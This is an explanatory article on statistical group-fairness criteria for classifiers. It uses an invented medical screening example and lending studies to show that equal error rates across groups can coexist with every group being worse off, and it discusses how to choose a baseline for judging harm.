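# Equal but equally bad: how a classifier can satisfy group fairness and harm every group

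## Classifiers, error rates and the criteria of group fairness

Group-fairness criteria are statistical tests for automated decisions about people. A decision rule passes a test if a particular rate, such as the share of people selected or the share of cases missed, is the same across groups such as men and women. A medical screening programme can pass all the standard tests and still leave both groups worse off than no screening would.

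The tests apply to classifiers. A binary classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes, for example by granting or refusing a loan, or by flagging a patient for follow-up or not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, describe a classifier as a function that turns what we can observe about a person into a guess about something we cannot. The unknown may be a future event, such as whether an applicant will repay, or a present fact that nobody has checked yet, as with most illness. Many classifiers compute a risk score for each person and then assign "yes" to everyone whose score is above some threshold.

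### Four outcomes and four rates

Take an invented programme that screens two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In each group 100 people have the illness. The programme's classifier, the original screener, produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 90 found | 10 missed | 100 |
| Group A, healthy | 90 false alarms | 810 correctly left alone | 900 |
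| Group B, ill | 70 found | 30 missed | 100 |
| Group B, healthy | 90 false alarms | 810 correctly left alone | 900 |

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such a table. The original screener is right about 900 people in A and 880 in B, while a programme that flagged nobody would be right about 900 in each. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the similar example of cancers that affect fewer than 1% of people, where a classifier that always answers "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate but detects no cases. Analysts therefore split performance into separate rates.

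| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ everyone | 180/1,000 = 18% | 160/1,000 = 16% | 2 points |
| Recall | ill and flagged ÷ all ill | 90/100 = 90% | 70/100 = 70% | 20 points |
| False-alarm rate | healthy and flagged ÷ all healthy | 90/900 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% | 0 |
| Precision | ill and flagged ÷ all flagged | 90/180 = 50% | 70/160 = 43.75% | 6.25 points |

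Statisticians usually call recall the "true positive rate", the false-alarm rate the "false positive rate" and precision the "positive predictive value". The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags divided by all flags. That definition would give 50% for group A, although only 10% of A's healthy members get a false alarm.

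Recall matters most to people who are ill, of whom the programme misses 30 in B and 10 in A. The false-alarm rate matters most to healthy people, for whom a false alarm means needless follow-up and worry. Precision matters most to flagged patients and their doctors, because it is the chance that the flag is right.

The rates also constrain one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties them to the prevalence $p$, the share of the group that has the condition:

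$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

For group B, the equation gives a false-alarm rate of 1/9 × 0.5625/0.4375 × 0.7, or 10%, as in the table. Prevalence and the false-alarm rate are the same in A and B, so B's lower recall also lowers its precision. The original screener therefore has one fault, lower recall in B, which affects several rates.

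### Why researchers began to compare groups

Much of the field grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the Broward County data supports both claims. ProPublica had compared false-alarm rates, while Northpointe had compared precision.

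Neither side wanted equal numbers for their own sake. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, describes the research as an attempt to detect and mitigate unfairness, especially models' tendency to learn patterns of discrimination from their data. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed statement of its aims. After looking at its early cases, however, they find it uncontroversial that the underlying motive is to help people whom these systems unjustifiably harm.

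Comparing error rates can serve that aim even before anyone changes a classifier. Barocas and colleagues argue that the comparison shows who is harmed by mistakes, and that publishing error rates by group gives decision makers a reason to collect better data and build better models. In the screening example, a report that listed only the total number of cases found (160 out of 200) would hide that the programme misses ill people in B three times as often as in A.

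### Five criteria

In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means a person is ill and $Y=0$ means the person is healthy. $\hat{Y}=1$ means the classifier flags the person. $P_A$ and $P_B$ are probabilities within groups A and B, and a vertical bar means "given that".

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when selection rates are equal:

$$P_A(\hat{Y}=1) = P_B(\hat{Y}=1)$$

Demographic parity requires that a person picked at random from either group have the same chance of being flagged. The original screener narrowly fails, flagging 18% of one group and 16% of the other. The formula does not include $Y$, so it ignores who is ill. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections on that ground. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, as long as the percentages matched. Even a classifier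 that never made a mistake would fail if the condition were more common in one group.

Their remedy was to compare like with like, ill people with ill people. Equal opportunity holds when recall is equal:

$$P_A(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1) = P_B(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1)$$

Equal opportunity requires that an ill person have the same chance of being flagged in either group. The name makes more sense in lending, where it means that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in either group. The original screener fails this criterion badly, with a gap of 20 points between the groups.

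Predictive equality applies the same idea to people without the condition. The term comes from Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, and the criterion holds when false-alarm rates are equal:

$$P_A(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0) = P_B(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0)$$

If false positive rates are equal, a healthy person is equally likely to get a false alarm in either group. The original screener meets this criterion, with a rate of 10% in both groups. COMPAS did not meet it, and this was the core of ProPublica's complaint.

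Equalised odds combines the last two conditions:

$$P_A(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y) = P_B(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

Equalised odds requires that, among people who are ill, the chance of a flag be the same in every group, and likewise among people who are not ill. The original screener fails because its recall differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues recommended the criterion partly because a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and partly because it penalises models that work well only for the majority. They wrote that it makes accuracy "equally high" in all groups, but the equation requires only that accuracy be equal, so bad classifiers can satisfy it too.

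Predictive parity, the standard to which Northpointe appealed, holds when precision is equal:

$$P_A(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1) = P_B(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1)$$

This formula reverses the condition and the event. It gives the share of flagged people who are ill, and the criterion requires that share to be equal across groups, so that a flag means the same thing whoever receives it. According to *FairBED* (2026), a paper on fairness in the design of experiments, healthcare increasingly gives this criterion priority. The original screener fails it because a flag is right half the time in group A and about 44% of the time in group B.

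The classifier therefore meets one of the five criteria. A related requirement, calibration, applies to risk scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. For example, within each group, about 30% of the people who receive a score of 30% should turn out to have the condition. Chouldechova points out that a well-calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a threshold turns it into decisions, because scores may be spread differently in the two groups.

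Most of these criteria have other names in the literature. Barocas and colleagues group them under "independence" (demographic parity), "separation" (equalised odds) and "sufficiency" (predictive parity together with its counterpart for people the classifier does not flag). Chouldechova calls equalised odds "error rate balance". Corbett-Davies and colleagues warn that some writers use "predictive parity" to mean calibration.

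### Gaps, levels and tolerances

Hardly anyone insists on exact equality in practice. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, give two reasons: exact equality often makes a classifier considerably worse at its task, and with finite data it is typically out of reach anyway. With only 100 ill people in each group, luck alone could move the measured recall by several points. The usual solution is a tolerance $\delta$, an allowed gap:

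$$|\text{rate in A} - \text{rate in B}| \le \delta$$

Setting $\delta$ to zero restores the requirement of exact equality. With a tolerance of 5 points, the original screener would pass demographic parity as well as predictive equality. It would still fail predictive parity narrowly and equal opportunity by a wide margin. Equalised odds involves two gaps, and Weerts, in the online course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, summarises them by the larger one, which here is again 20 points.

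A tolerance can also be a ratio. The best-known example is the "80 percent rule" for hiring in the United States, under which a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. The rule's legal future is in doubt. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, has proposed rescinding the guidelines employers have relied on for 50 years. The original screener would pass a four-fifths standard on selection rates, with a ratio of 0.89, but fail it on recall, with a ratio of 0.78. The choice between a difference and a ratio matters most when rates are low. If recall were 4% in A and 2% in B, the difference would be only 2 points, but the programme would find ill people in A twice as often.

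That last case depends on the distinction between gap and level. The gap is the difference between two groups' rates, and the level is how high or low each rate is. All five criteria are conditions on gaps. Weerts advises analysts to look at all the rates for each group, because you can't tell the level of the rates from the gap alone.

A different limitation has had far more attention. When a condition is more common in one group than in the other, several of these criteria normally cannot hold together. Chouldechova proved this, as did Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The screening example avoids that conflict because the illness affects 10% of each group. A screener for A and B could meet all five criteria at once, so if it then served both groups badly, the conflict between criteria would not be the reason.

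## Why equal rates can be equally bad

The reason would be that every one of the criteria compares one group's rate with another's, and two rates can be equal at any height. Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Whether a classifier meets a group-fairness criterion depends only on the gap between the groups.
2. How well a group fares depends on levels, such as how many of its ill members the programme finds.
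3. The gap can be zero at bad levels as well as at good ones.

A classifier can therefore meet the criterion whether it serves the groups well or badly.

### Gaps and levels

Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups, so equally poor rates can satisfy them. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues, 2024) writes six of these criteria as differences between groups and calls a difference of zero "perfect fairness". For equal opportunity, the difference is zero whether recall is 90% in both groups or 10% in both. Poor rates can also pass when a criterion allows some difference. If the allowed gap is 5 percentage points, rates of 92% and 90% pass, and so do rates of 12% and 10%. Under a four-fifths rule, which requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, 100% and 80% pass, and so do 10% and 8%.

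Judging fairness by comparing groups' rates can even favor a classifier that serves every group worse. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, imagine one model with a recall of 50% in its worst-served group and 60% in its best-served group, and another with 65% and 95%. The second model finds more of the true cases in both groups. But the first is fairer according to differential fairness, which is based on the ratio between the best and worst groups, and according to the plain difference in recall (10 points against 30).

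Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that all fairness metrics, not just the familiar five, reduce to similarity of outcomes between groups. They include "individual fairness", the rule that similar people should get similar decisions, which they regard as empty until someone specifies what makes people similar. Even if they are wrong about that, individual fairness does not rule out equal harm, because a programme that gives everybody the same answer satisfies it. Poe and El Mestari add the qualification that researchers count similarity as fair only when it benefits an underprivileged group. If the criteria contained that condition, they would depend on more than gaps between groups, but the condition is absent from the equations and people apply it when they decide where to use a metric.

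As for levels, an ill member of B has a 70% chance that the original screener will find the illness, whatever the figure is in A. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in the five-author version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the same point with a simple model of diabetes screening. A patient who has diabetes gains the benefit of early treatment, less the cost and trouble of the test. A patient who doesn't have it only bears the cost and trouble. Added up over a group, this gives:

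$$\text{group's total} = (\text{ill people found} \times \text{net benefit of a find}) - (\text{false alarms} \times \text{cost of a false alarm})$$

The sum does not include the other group's results. Someone who thinks that inequality is itself bad for people could add a term for it. A zero gap would then mean that this one harm was absent, but the other harms in the sum could still be any size.

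### Two screeners that ignore the patients

Real decision rules can also have bad rates that are equal across groups. Suppose the health authority replaces the original screener with a random screener, which flags 10% of each group by lottery. In each group, it flags on average 10 of the 100 ill people and 90 of the 900 healthy people. Or suppose the authority instead installs a flag-everyone screener, which sends all 2,000 people for follow-up.

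| | Original, group A | Original, group B | Random, each group | Flag-everyone, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 90 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 90 | 90 | 90 | 900 |
| Selection rate | 18% | 16% | 10% | 100% |
| Recall | 90% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Precision | 50% | 43.75% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% | 82% | 10% |

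Both replacements give A and B identical figures in every row, so both pass all five criteria without a tolerance, while the original screener passes one.

The random screener finds 20 ill people, while the original found 160. It raises as many false alarms as before, 90 in each group, so missing 140 more cases benefits nobody. If finding an illness has any value, the change is bad for both A and B, even though the random screener fails none of the criteria and the original fails four.

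Whether the flag-everyone screener is bad depends on what a false alarm costs. It finds all 200 ill people but raises 1,800 false alarms, ten times as many as the original. If follow-up means a cheap blood test and early treatment does a great deal of good, calling everybody in may be sensible. If follow-up means surgery to take a tissue sample, it probably isn't. The five criteria are met in either case, and they would be met at any setting of the lottery in between. If a screener flags each person with probability $q$, whatever the person's health or group, then

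$$\text{selection rate} = \text{recall} = \text{false-alarm rate} = q, \qquad \text{precision} = p$$

where $p$ is the prevalence. Chouldechova's equation confirms the last part: when recall equals the false-alarm rate the two cancel, and precision has to equal prevalence. Since prevalence is the same in A and B, every value of $q$ above zero passes everything.

These figures are averages. In a single year the lottery might find 7 ill people in A and 13 in B, and an auditor who allowed a 5-point gap in recall would fail it. The next year it might pass. But the criteria concern probabilities, and the lottery's are the same for both groups.

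Specialists already know that equal rates can be equally bad. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) note that a classifier that guesses at random or gives everyone the same answer perfectly satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. Mittelstadt and colleagues call most group-fairness criteria "underspecified". A classifier meets demographic parity if it gives positive decisions to the same share of each group, even if that share is 0% or 100%. A requirement of equal recall likewise doesn't specify what the recall should be.

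Brzezinski and colleagues checked this by generating every possible table of results for 56 people in two groups, more than 553 million tables, and calculating six fairness measures for each. They found that perfect fairness is compatible with any level of accuracy. They counted every table as equally probable, so their frequencies are a poor guide to how real classifiers behave, but the argument here depends only on such results being possible.

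### Unequal prevalence, empty denominators and calibration

The random screener passes all the fairness criteria because the illness is equally common in A and B. If only 50 of B's 1,000 members were ill, the screener would flag 5 ill people in B and raise 95 false alarms. B's selection rate, recall and false-alarm rate would all still be 10%, but its precision would fall to 5%, compared with 10% in A. The random screener would then fail predictive parity, and the flag-everyone screener would fail it by the same margin.

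When prevalence differs, then, predictive parity rules out lotteries but not bad service. A screener that flagged only the most obvious cases might find 2 of the 100 ill people in A and 1 of the 50 in B, with no false alarms. In both groups, recall would be 2%, the false-alarm rate zero and precision 100%. The screener would miss 147 of the 150 ill people, yet it would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive equality, equalised odds and predictive parity exactly, with selection rates only a tenth of a percentage point apart.

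If the programme flags nobody, its selection rate, recall and false-alarm rate are zero in both groups, so it passes four criteria. But its precision is 0/0, which has no value, so predictive parity can't be assessed. Brzezinski and colleagues treat such cases as undefined, and warn that people who can't measure fairness may also be unable to act on unfair predictions. If the programme flagged just one person in each group, both correctly, its precision would be 100% in both groups.

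Calibration seems more demanding, because it requires the share of people with a given score who are actually ill to match that score. It excludes some bad scores, such as random ones, because people randomly assigned 80% are ill no more often than people assigned 5%. It also excludes a score that puts everyone's risk at 30%, because only 10% of the people in the programme are ill.

When prevalence is 10% in both groups, giving everyone a score of 10% satisfies calibration. It also gives ill people the same average score in both groups, and healthy people likewise. Kleinberg and colleagues use this construction in their own paper and concede that it is "not a particularly informative risk assignment". A doctor could not use it to tell ill patients from healthy ones. With a threshold below 10% it becomes the flag-everyone screener, and with a threshold above 10% it flags nobody. If B had only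 50 ill members, scores of 10% for everyone in A and 5% for everyone in B would still be calibrated, but a threshold of 8% would send all of A for follow-up and none of B.

Some writers define calibration more loosely. In the original version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) require only that people with the same score have the condition equally often in each group. They point out that even a reversed score, which shows a true risk of 5% as 95%, would meet this definition.

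Corbett-Davies and Goel also tried a partial version of the averaging trick on the COMPAS data from Broward County, where black defendants had the higher false-alarm rate. They merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger pools and gave everyone in a pool its average score, which discarded information that could tell these people apart. Fewer and fewer of them scored above the threshold for detention, whether or not they would have reoffended, so the false-alarm rate fell. By the time it matched the rate for white defendants, the scores for black defendants were barely better than guesswork. Given one defendant who would reoffend and one who would not, they ranked the two correctly 57% of the time, compared with 76% for the original scores and 50% for a coin toss. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the black defendants still facing detention "simply unlucky", since they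 were not the riskiest ones.

### Closing a gap by enlarging the pool

A gap can also close without any change in the decisions about the people already in the system. Suppose the screening programme had first invited only 550 members of B, all 100 who were ill and 450 of the 900 who were healthy, and raised 90 false alarms. B's false-alarm rate would be 90/450, or 20%, which is twice the rate in A, so the programme would fail predictive equality. If the organisers then invited B's other 450 healthy members, who were so obviously healthy that the classifier flagged none of them, the rate would fall to 90/900, or 10%, and the programme would pass.

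The same 90 people have had a false alarm, and the only change is that 450 more healthy people have sat through an appointment that didn't benefit them. B's selection rate also appears to improve, dropping from 29% to 16%, within 2 points of A's. Recall and precision stay the same because healthy people who weren't flagged aren't part of either calculation.

Corbett-Davies and Goel describe this mechanism, without figures, in a setting where the harm is greater than a wasted appointment. In their example, prosecutors start to enforce low-level drug laws disproportionately against black people. The newly arrested defendants pose little risk of violence, so they are released until trial. The number of detained black defendants who would not have reoffended stays the same, but the total number of black defendants who would not have reoffended grows, so the false-alarm rate for black defendants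 falls. If that rate started out higher than the rate for white defendants, as it was with COMPAS, the policy narrows the gap even though it arguably hurts black people.

This complicates the advice to look at levels as well as gaps. B's false-alarm rate is a level, and it halved without making anyone better off. A rate reflects how people fare only while the pool of people it is calculated over stays fixed, so an auditor also needs the counts and some idea of how people came to be in that pool.

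### The objection from accuracy

One objection is that the screeners above are only arithmetical curiosities, because nobody would deploy a lottery as a medical test. Developers choose classifiers because they predict well, and add fairness as a further condition. Mittelstadt and colleagues agree that developers generally look for the most accurate model, or the best on a similar measure, among those that are equal enough. Brzezinski and colleagues raise the objection against their own method, noting that people are unlikely to use a classifier that does worse than always giving the most common answer. They reply that what counts as good enough varies by application, and that a classifier can perform badly for a time when the world changes and its training data no longer fit.

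Requiring accuracy does rule out the crudest examples. The original screener is right about 89% of people, the lottery about 82% and the flag-everyone screener about 10%. But accuracy is a second standard, and anyone who appeals to it in effect concedes that the fairness criterion doesn't secure good results by itself. The question is then whether accuracy can do so.

Accuracy often can't rule out a classifier that fails every group, because it counts a missed illness and a false alarm as one error each. Flagging nobody is 90% accurate, just above the original screener, so a developer who picked the most accurate of these four options would flag nobody. Requiring equal recall as well wouldn't change that choice, since recall would be zero in every group. Flagging nobody becomes more accurate as the illness becomes rarer, and the fairness criterion also becomes easier to meet. In the tables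 that Brzezinski and colleagues generated, exactly equal recall became more common as true cases became scarcer.

A diabetes example from Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues shows how far accuracy and welfare can diverge. The most accurate classifier flags only people whose risk of diabetes is above 50%. But if the benefit of early treatment is 50 times the cost of a test, patients do best when everyone with a risk above 2% is tested. The researchers discuss a medical proposal with a threshold of 1.5%, which would mean testing 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, although only 11% and 9% of these groups have diabetes. If each decision to test is counted as a prediction of diabetes, the policy is correct for roughly 30% of Asian Americans and fewer than 40% of white Americans. Testing nobody would be correct for 89% and 91%.

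A developer could protect patients by giving missed illnesses more weight than false alarms, but this would not make the fairness criterion any more informative.

Overall accuracy is also an average, so it can hide what happens to particular groups. Maheshwari and colleagues study groups formed by combining traits such as gender, race and age. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of traits, and most people belong to neither the best-served group nor the worst-served one. A classifier can therefore get worse for both of those groups with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy.

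Finally, the objection assumes that whoever has to pass the test also wants good predictions, or that someone is checking for them. A legal test need not include that check. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that Meta could satisfy the metrics in a settlement over its advertising by reducing the better-served groups' access to opportunities, because the metrics don't stop the total number of ads shown from falling.

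## What counts as harming every group

If Meta met its fairness targets by showing fewer ads to everyone, critics could say that it had harmed every group. Meta could answer that people still saw more ads for housing or jobs than they would without its platform. Both statements could be true, because they compare users' situation with different alternatives, or baselines. The claim that a classifier harms every group is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline, the measure of benefit, and whether it refers to groups as wholes or the people in them.

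### Benefit points and four baselines

We can compare the screeners on one scale by putting numbers into the earlier formula for a group's total. Suppose finding an ill person adds 20 benefit points and each false alarm subtracts 3. Everyone else counts as 0, including ill people the programme misses, since they are no worse off than with no screening. The original screener is then worth 20 × 90 − 3 × 90, or 1,530 points, to group A.

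| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 | 0 |
| Original screener | 1,530 | 1,130 |
| Random screener | −70 | −70 |
| Flag-everyone screener | −700 | −700 |

The random screener and the flag-everyone screener pass all five fairness criteria, but both leave groups A and B worse off than no screening. A person picked at random has a 10% chance of being ill, so flagging that person loses 0.7 points on average (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7). The flag-everyone screener loses ten times as much as the random screener because it flags ten times as many people. The original screener fails four of the criteria, yet both groups gain from it.

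No screening is one possible baseline. We could also compare a classifier with the system or human practice it replaces, or with the best feasible classifier. A fourth baseline is an absolute entitlement, a level of service that people have a right to regardless of the alternatives.

The choice can reverse the verdict even on the original screener. Suppose doctors used to examine all 2,000 people in person, and found 95 of the 100 ill people in each group with 90 false alarms. Suppose also that the classifier's data allow no better rule for A, but that a lower threshold in B would find 90 ill people but produce 180 false alarms. Finally, suppose patients are entitled to a test that finds at least 80% of cases.

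| Baseline | Level in A | Level in B | Original screener in A | Original screener in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 0 points | 0 points | 1,530 better | 1,130 better |
| Doctors' examinations | 1,630 points | 1,630 points | 100 worse | 500 worse |
| Best feasible classifier | 1,530 points | 1,260 points | equal | 130 worse |
| Entitlement | 80% recall | 80% recall | met (90%) | not met (70%) |

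The same screener benefits both groups, harms both groups or falls short only in B, depending on the row.

Each baseline has a weakness. Any test that works at all easily beats no screening. If existing practice is poor, a bad classifier can look like progress. The best feasible classifier is hard to identify, and using it as the baseline turns every missed improvement into a harm. Many people would say that a programme that gives B 1,130 points when it could have given 1,260 has helped B less than it should have, but has not harmed B. An entitlement baseline requires somebody to justify the number of points each group is entitled to. Researchers who propose a no-harm condition for classifiers have to choose among the same baselines.

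The counterfactual comparative account in moral philosophy seems to offer a general answer. It holds that an event harms a person if it leaves that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Whether the lottery harms A and B then depends on what the health authority would have done instead. If it would have kept the original screener, the lottery leaves A worse off by 1,600 points and B by 1,200. If it would have closed the programme, the lottery leaves each group worse off by 70 points.

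A standard difficulty for this account is preemption, where something equally bad would have happened anyway. Suppose two suppliers offer the authority identical lotteries, and it would have bought the second if it had not bought the first. Both groups would have ended up at −70 either way, so the account implies that buying the first lottery harmed nobody. If the only other product was the flag-everyone screener, the account implies that the lottery benefits each group by 630 points. It seems wrong that a supplier could avoid the charge of harm because a competitor's product is worse.

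A defender of the account could reply that the harmful event is the authority's decision to run any worthless screening at all, and that without this decision both groups would have been at zero. This reply is reasonable, but it requires choosing no screening as the baseline on other grounds. Appealing to an entitlement avoids this difficulty, because a patient's claim to a test with 80% recall doesn't depend on which products were for sale.

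### When a positive decision is not a benefit

The verdict also depends on the values of 20 and 3. If a false alarm subtracted 2 points instead of 3, each group would score 20 points under the lottery and 200 under the flag-everyone screener, so both would be better than no screening. They become worse than no screening once the penalty exceeds about 2.2 points. If the penalty were only half a point, replacing the original screener with the flag-everyone screener would raise B's score from 1,355 points to 1,550 but lower A's from 1,755 to 1,550.

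What counts as harm varies with the use. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the examples of lower hiring rates in recruitment and missed cancers in screening. In both cases a positive decision helps at least some of the people who receive it, but in other systems it is a burden. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how Australia's "robodebt" system miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money. A Dutch system for detecting childcare benefit fraud led to wrongful accusations, mostly against low-income families and minorities. Accusing more families from other groups would have narrowed the gap in selection rates without helping anyone.

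Rates can also measure success at the wrong task. Baumann cites a healthcare algorithm that was supposed to find patients with high needs but used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. It favoured white patients, and fewer black patients got the support they needed. Recall calculated from such data is the share of expensive patients the system finds, so it could be high in every group even if the system missed many sick people whose care had cost little.

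Lending is harder to classify, because the same approval can help one borrower and hurt another. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a model of what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score and a borrower who defaults loses 150. For someone who repays with probability $p$, the average effect of getting a loan is

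$$75p - 150(1-p) = 225p - 150$$

The result is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. Below that, approval lowers the borrower's score on average.

A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan makes a profit on average only from people whose chance of repaying is above 80%. If its only goal is profit, it therefore lends only to people who can expect to gain. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that profit-maximising lending cannot lower a group's average score as long as the bank's standard is stricter than the borrower's break-even point.

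A fairness criterion can push lending past the break-even point. If one group has lower scores, demographic parity may require the bank to approve members of that group who are likely to lose from the loan. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing black and white Americans. Demographic parity lowered the black group's average score when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when it lost ten times as much. Equal opportunity did not lower the group's average in either case.

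Equal opportunity isn't always safer, however. In theory, each criterion can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the groups' scores and sizes. Equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. Liu and colleagues also found that if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, the criteria lower that group's average score in fewer circumstances.

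Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. A policy causes "active harm" if a group's average score falls below its starting point, and "relative harm" if the average ends up below the level that profit-maximising lending would have produced. Whether a policy harms every group can depend on which kind is meant. To equalise approval rates, the four-to-one bank approves more black applicants and fewer white applicants than it otherwise would. The white applicants it now turns away have slightly more than an 80% chance of repaying, so they would have gained from a loan on average. In the model, demographic parity therefore leaves both groups worse off than profit-maximising lending does, but only the black group's average score falls below its starting point.

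The credit scores are real, but Liu and colleagues assumed the gains and losses that follow a loan. Other researchers have tested the model mostly with further simulations because, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains, a lender could measure long-term harm directly only by deploying rules it expected to fail. That would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulation.

These simulations suggest the result depends heavily on circumstances. *FairSense* (2025), which uses the same dataset, reports that long-term fairness depends on the bank's profits and losses as well as its lending rule. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) simulates how repayment rates change under both criteria and other interventions. It links its findings to research on group lending, where training and leadership among borrowers improved repayment. Lenders may therefore be able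 to make loans more beneficial, as well as choose who gets them.

The most recent test is more favourable to fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) simulated 500,000 applicants drawn from the same kind of credit data. Liu and colleagues had assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. In the new study's main simulations, a refusal lowers the score by 50 points, so a loan can lower someone's score and still be better for them than a refusal. An applicant with a 55% chance of repaying loses about 26 points on average if the lender approves the loan, but 50 if it refuses. The loan is harmful compared with the applicant's starting score, but it is a benefit on the counterfactual comparative account.

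Valdrighi and colleagues varied the weight that the lender gives to fairness, from 0 to 1. In one version, being fairer meant lowering the refusal rate of the worst-served group. For every weight below about 0.19, some fairer policy was at least as good for both the lender and that group, and better for one of them, once scores had changed. If repayment raised scores by 150 points instead of 75, this was true of every weight below about 0.27. In another version, being fairer meant making refusal rates equal, which is demographic parity. The lender then also raised the approval threshold for white applicants, and its own results were best when it gave fairness no weight.

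These results measure fairness by how many people the lender refuses, so they don't show that the borrowers were better off. Valdrighi and colleagues show the danger with an extreme case in which a default lowers a score by 150 points and nothing can raise it. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, it approved more black applicants who were more likely to default than to repay, and the group's average chance of repaying fell. Yet the lender's accuracy improved at first, because defaults had lowered the applicants' scores and more of its later refusals were therefore correct. The refusal rate of the worst-served group didn't rise either, so the lender could report better accuracy and no loss of fairness while its customers became less creditworthy.

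### Groups and their members

Benefit points describe each group as a whole, so a programme can benefit every group and still harm many people, or harm every group and still save some lives. The original screener gives group A a net gain of 1,530 points, with 90 ill people gaining 20 points each, 90 healthy people losing 3 each, and the other 820 members neither gaining nor losing. The flag-everyone screener gives each group a net loss of 700 points, although 100 ill people in each group benefit from it.

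It is more reasonable to judge a programme by people's prospects before anyone knows the results than to call it harmful whenever one member loses. Almost every test produces false alarms, so the second standard would count almost all medical screening as harmful. Someone about whom we know only the 10% prevalence expects to lose 0.7 points from being flagged, while someone whose known risk is 30% expects to gain 3.9 points. The break-even risk is about 13%, so the flag-everyone screener is expected to harm the average member of both groups but benefit members whose known risk is above that level.

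A lending model can also give a group more money in total while leaving its individual members worse off. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) discusses a fairness-aware model that gave black applicants as a group substantially more financing. However, the average loan for a black applicant fell by 36%, and the overall false positive rate, which here measures how often applicants who should have been refused were approved, rose by 362%. The paper concludes that individual applicants were worse off and suggests that a substantial number probably ended up in debt. Baumann also identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off.

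Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, studied a related problem: narrowing the gap between groups can increase inequality within them. They assign a benefit $b_i$ to each person. A correct decision counts as 1, an undeserved favourable decision as 2 and an undeserved unfavourable decision as 0. They then measure the inequality of these benefits with an index from economics:

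$$I = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(\frac{b_i}{\mu}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of people and $\mu$ is their average benefit. The index is zero when everyone receives the same benefit. It splits exactly into a between-group part, which is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their own group's average, and a within-group part, which is the rest.

In a small example of ten people in three groups, the overall index for one classifier is 0.2. The group averages are 1, 0.75 and 1.25, which give a between-group part of 0.025. Seven eighths of the inequality lies within the groups, and comparing group averages would not reveal it. The within-group share was higher in the COMPAS data, where the overall index for one standard classifier reached almost 0.6 but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01.

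Speicher and colleagues prove that minimising only the between-group part of inequality can increase both the within-group part and the total. Suppose that, at a given level of accuracy, one classifier has the lowest total inequality and another has a smaller between-group part. The second classifier has a larger total, so its within-group part must be larger too.

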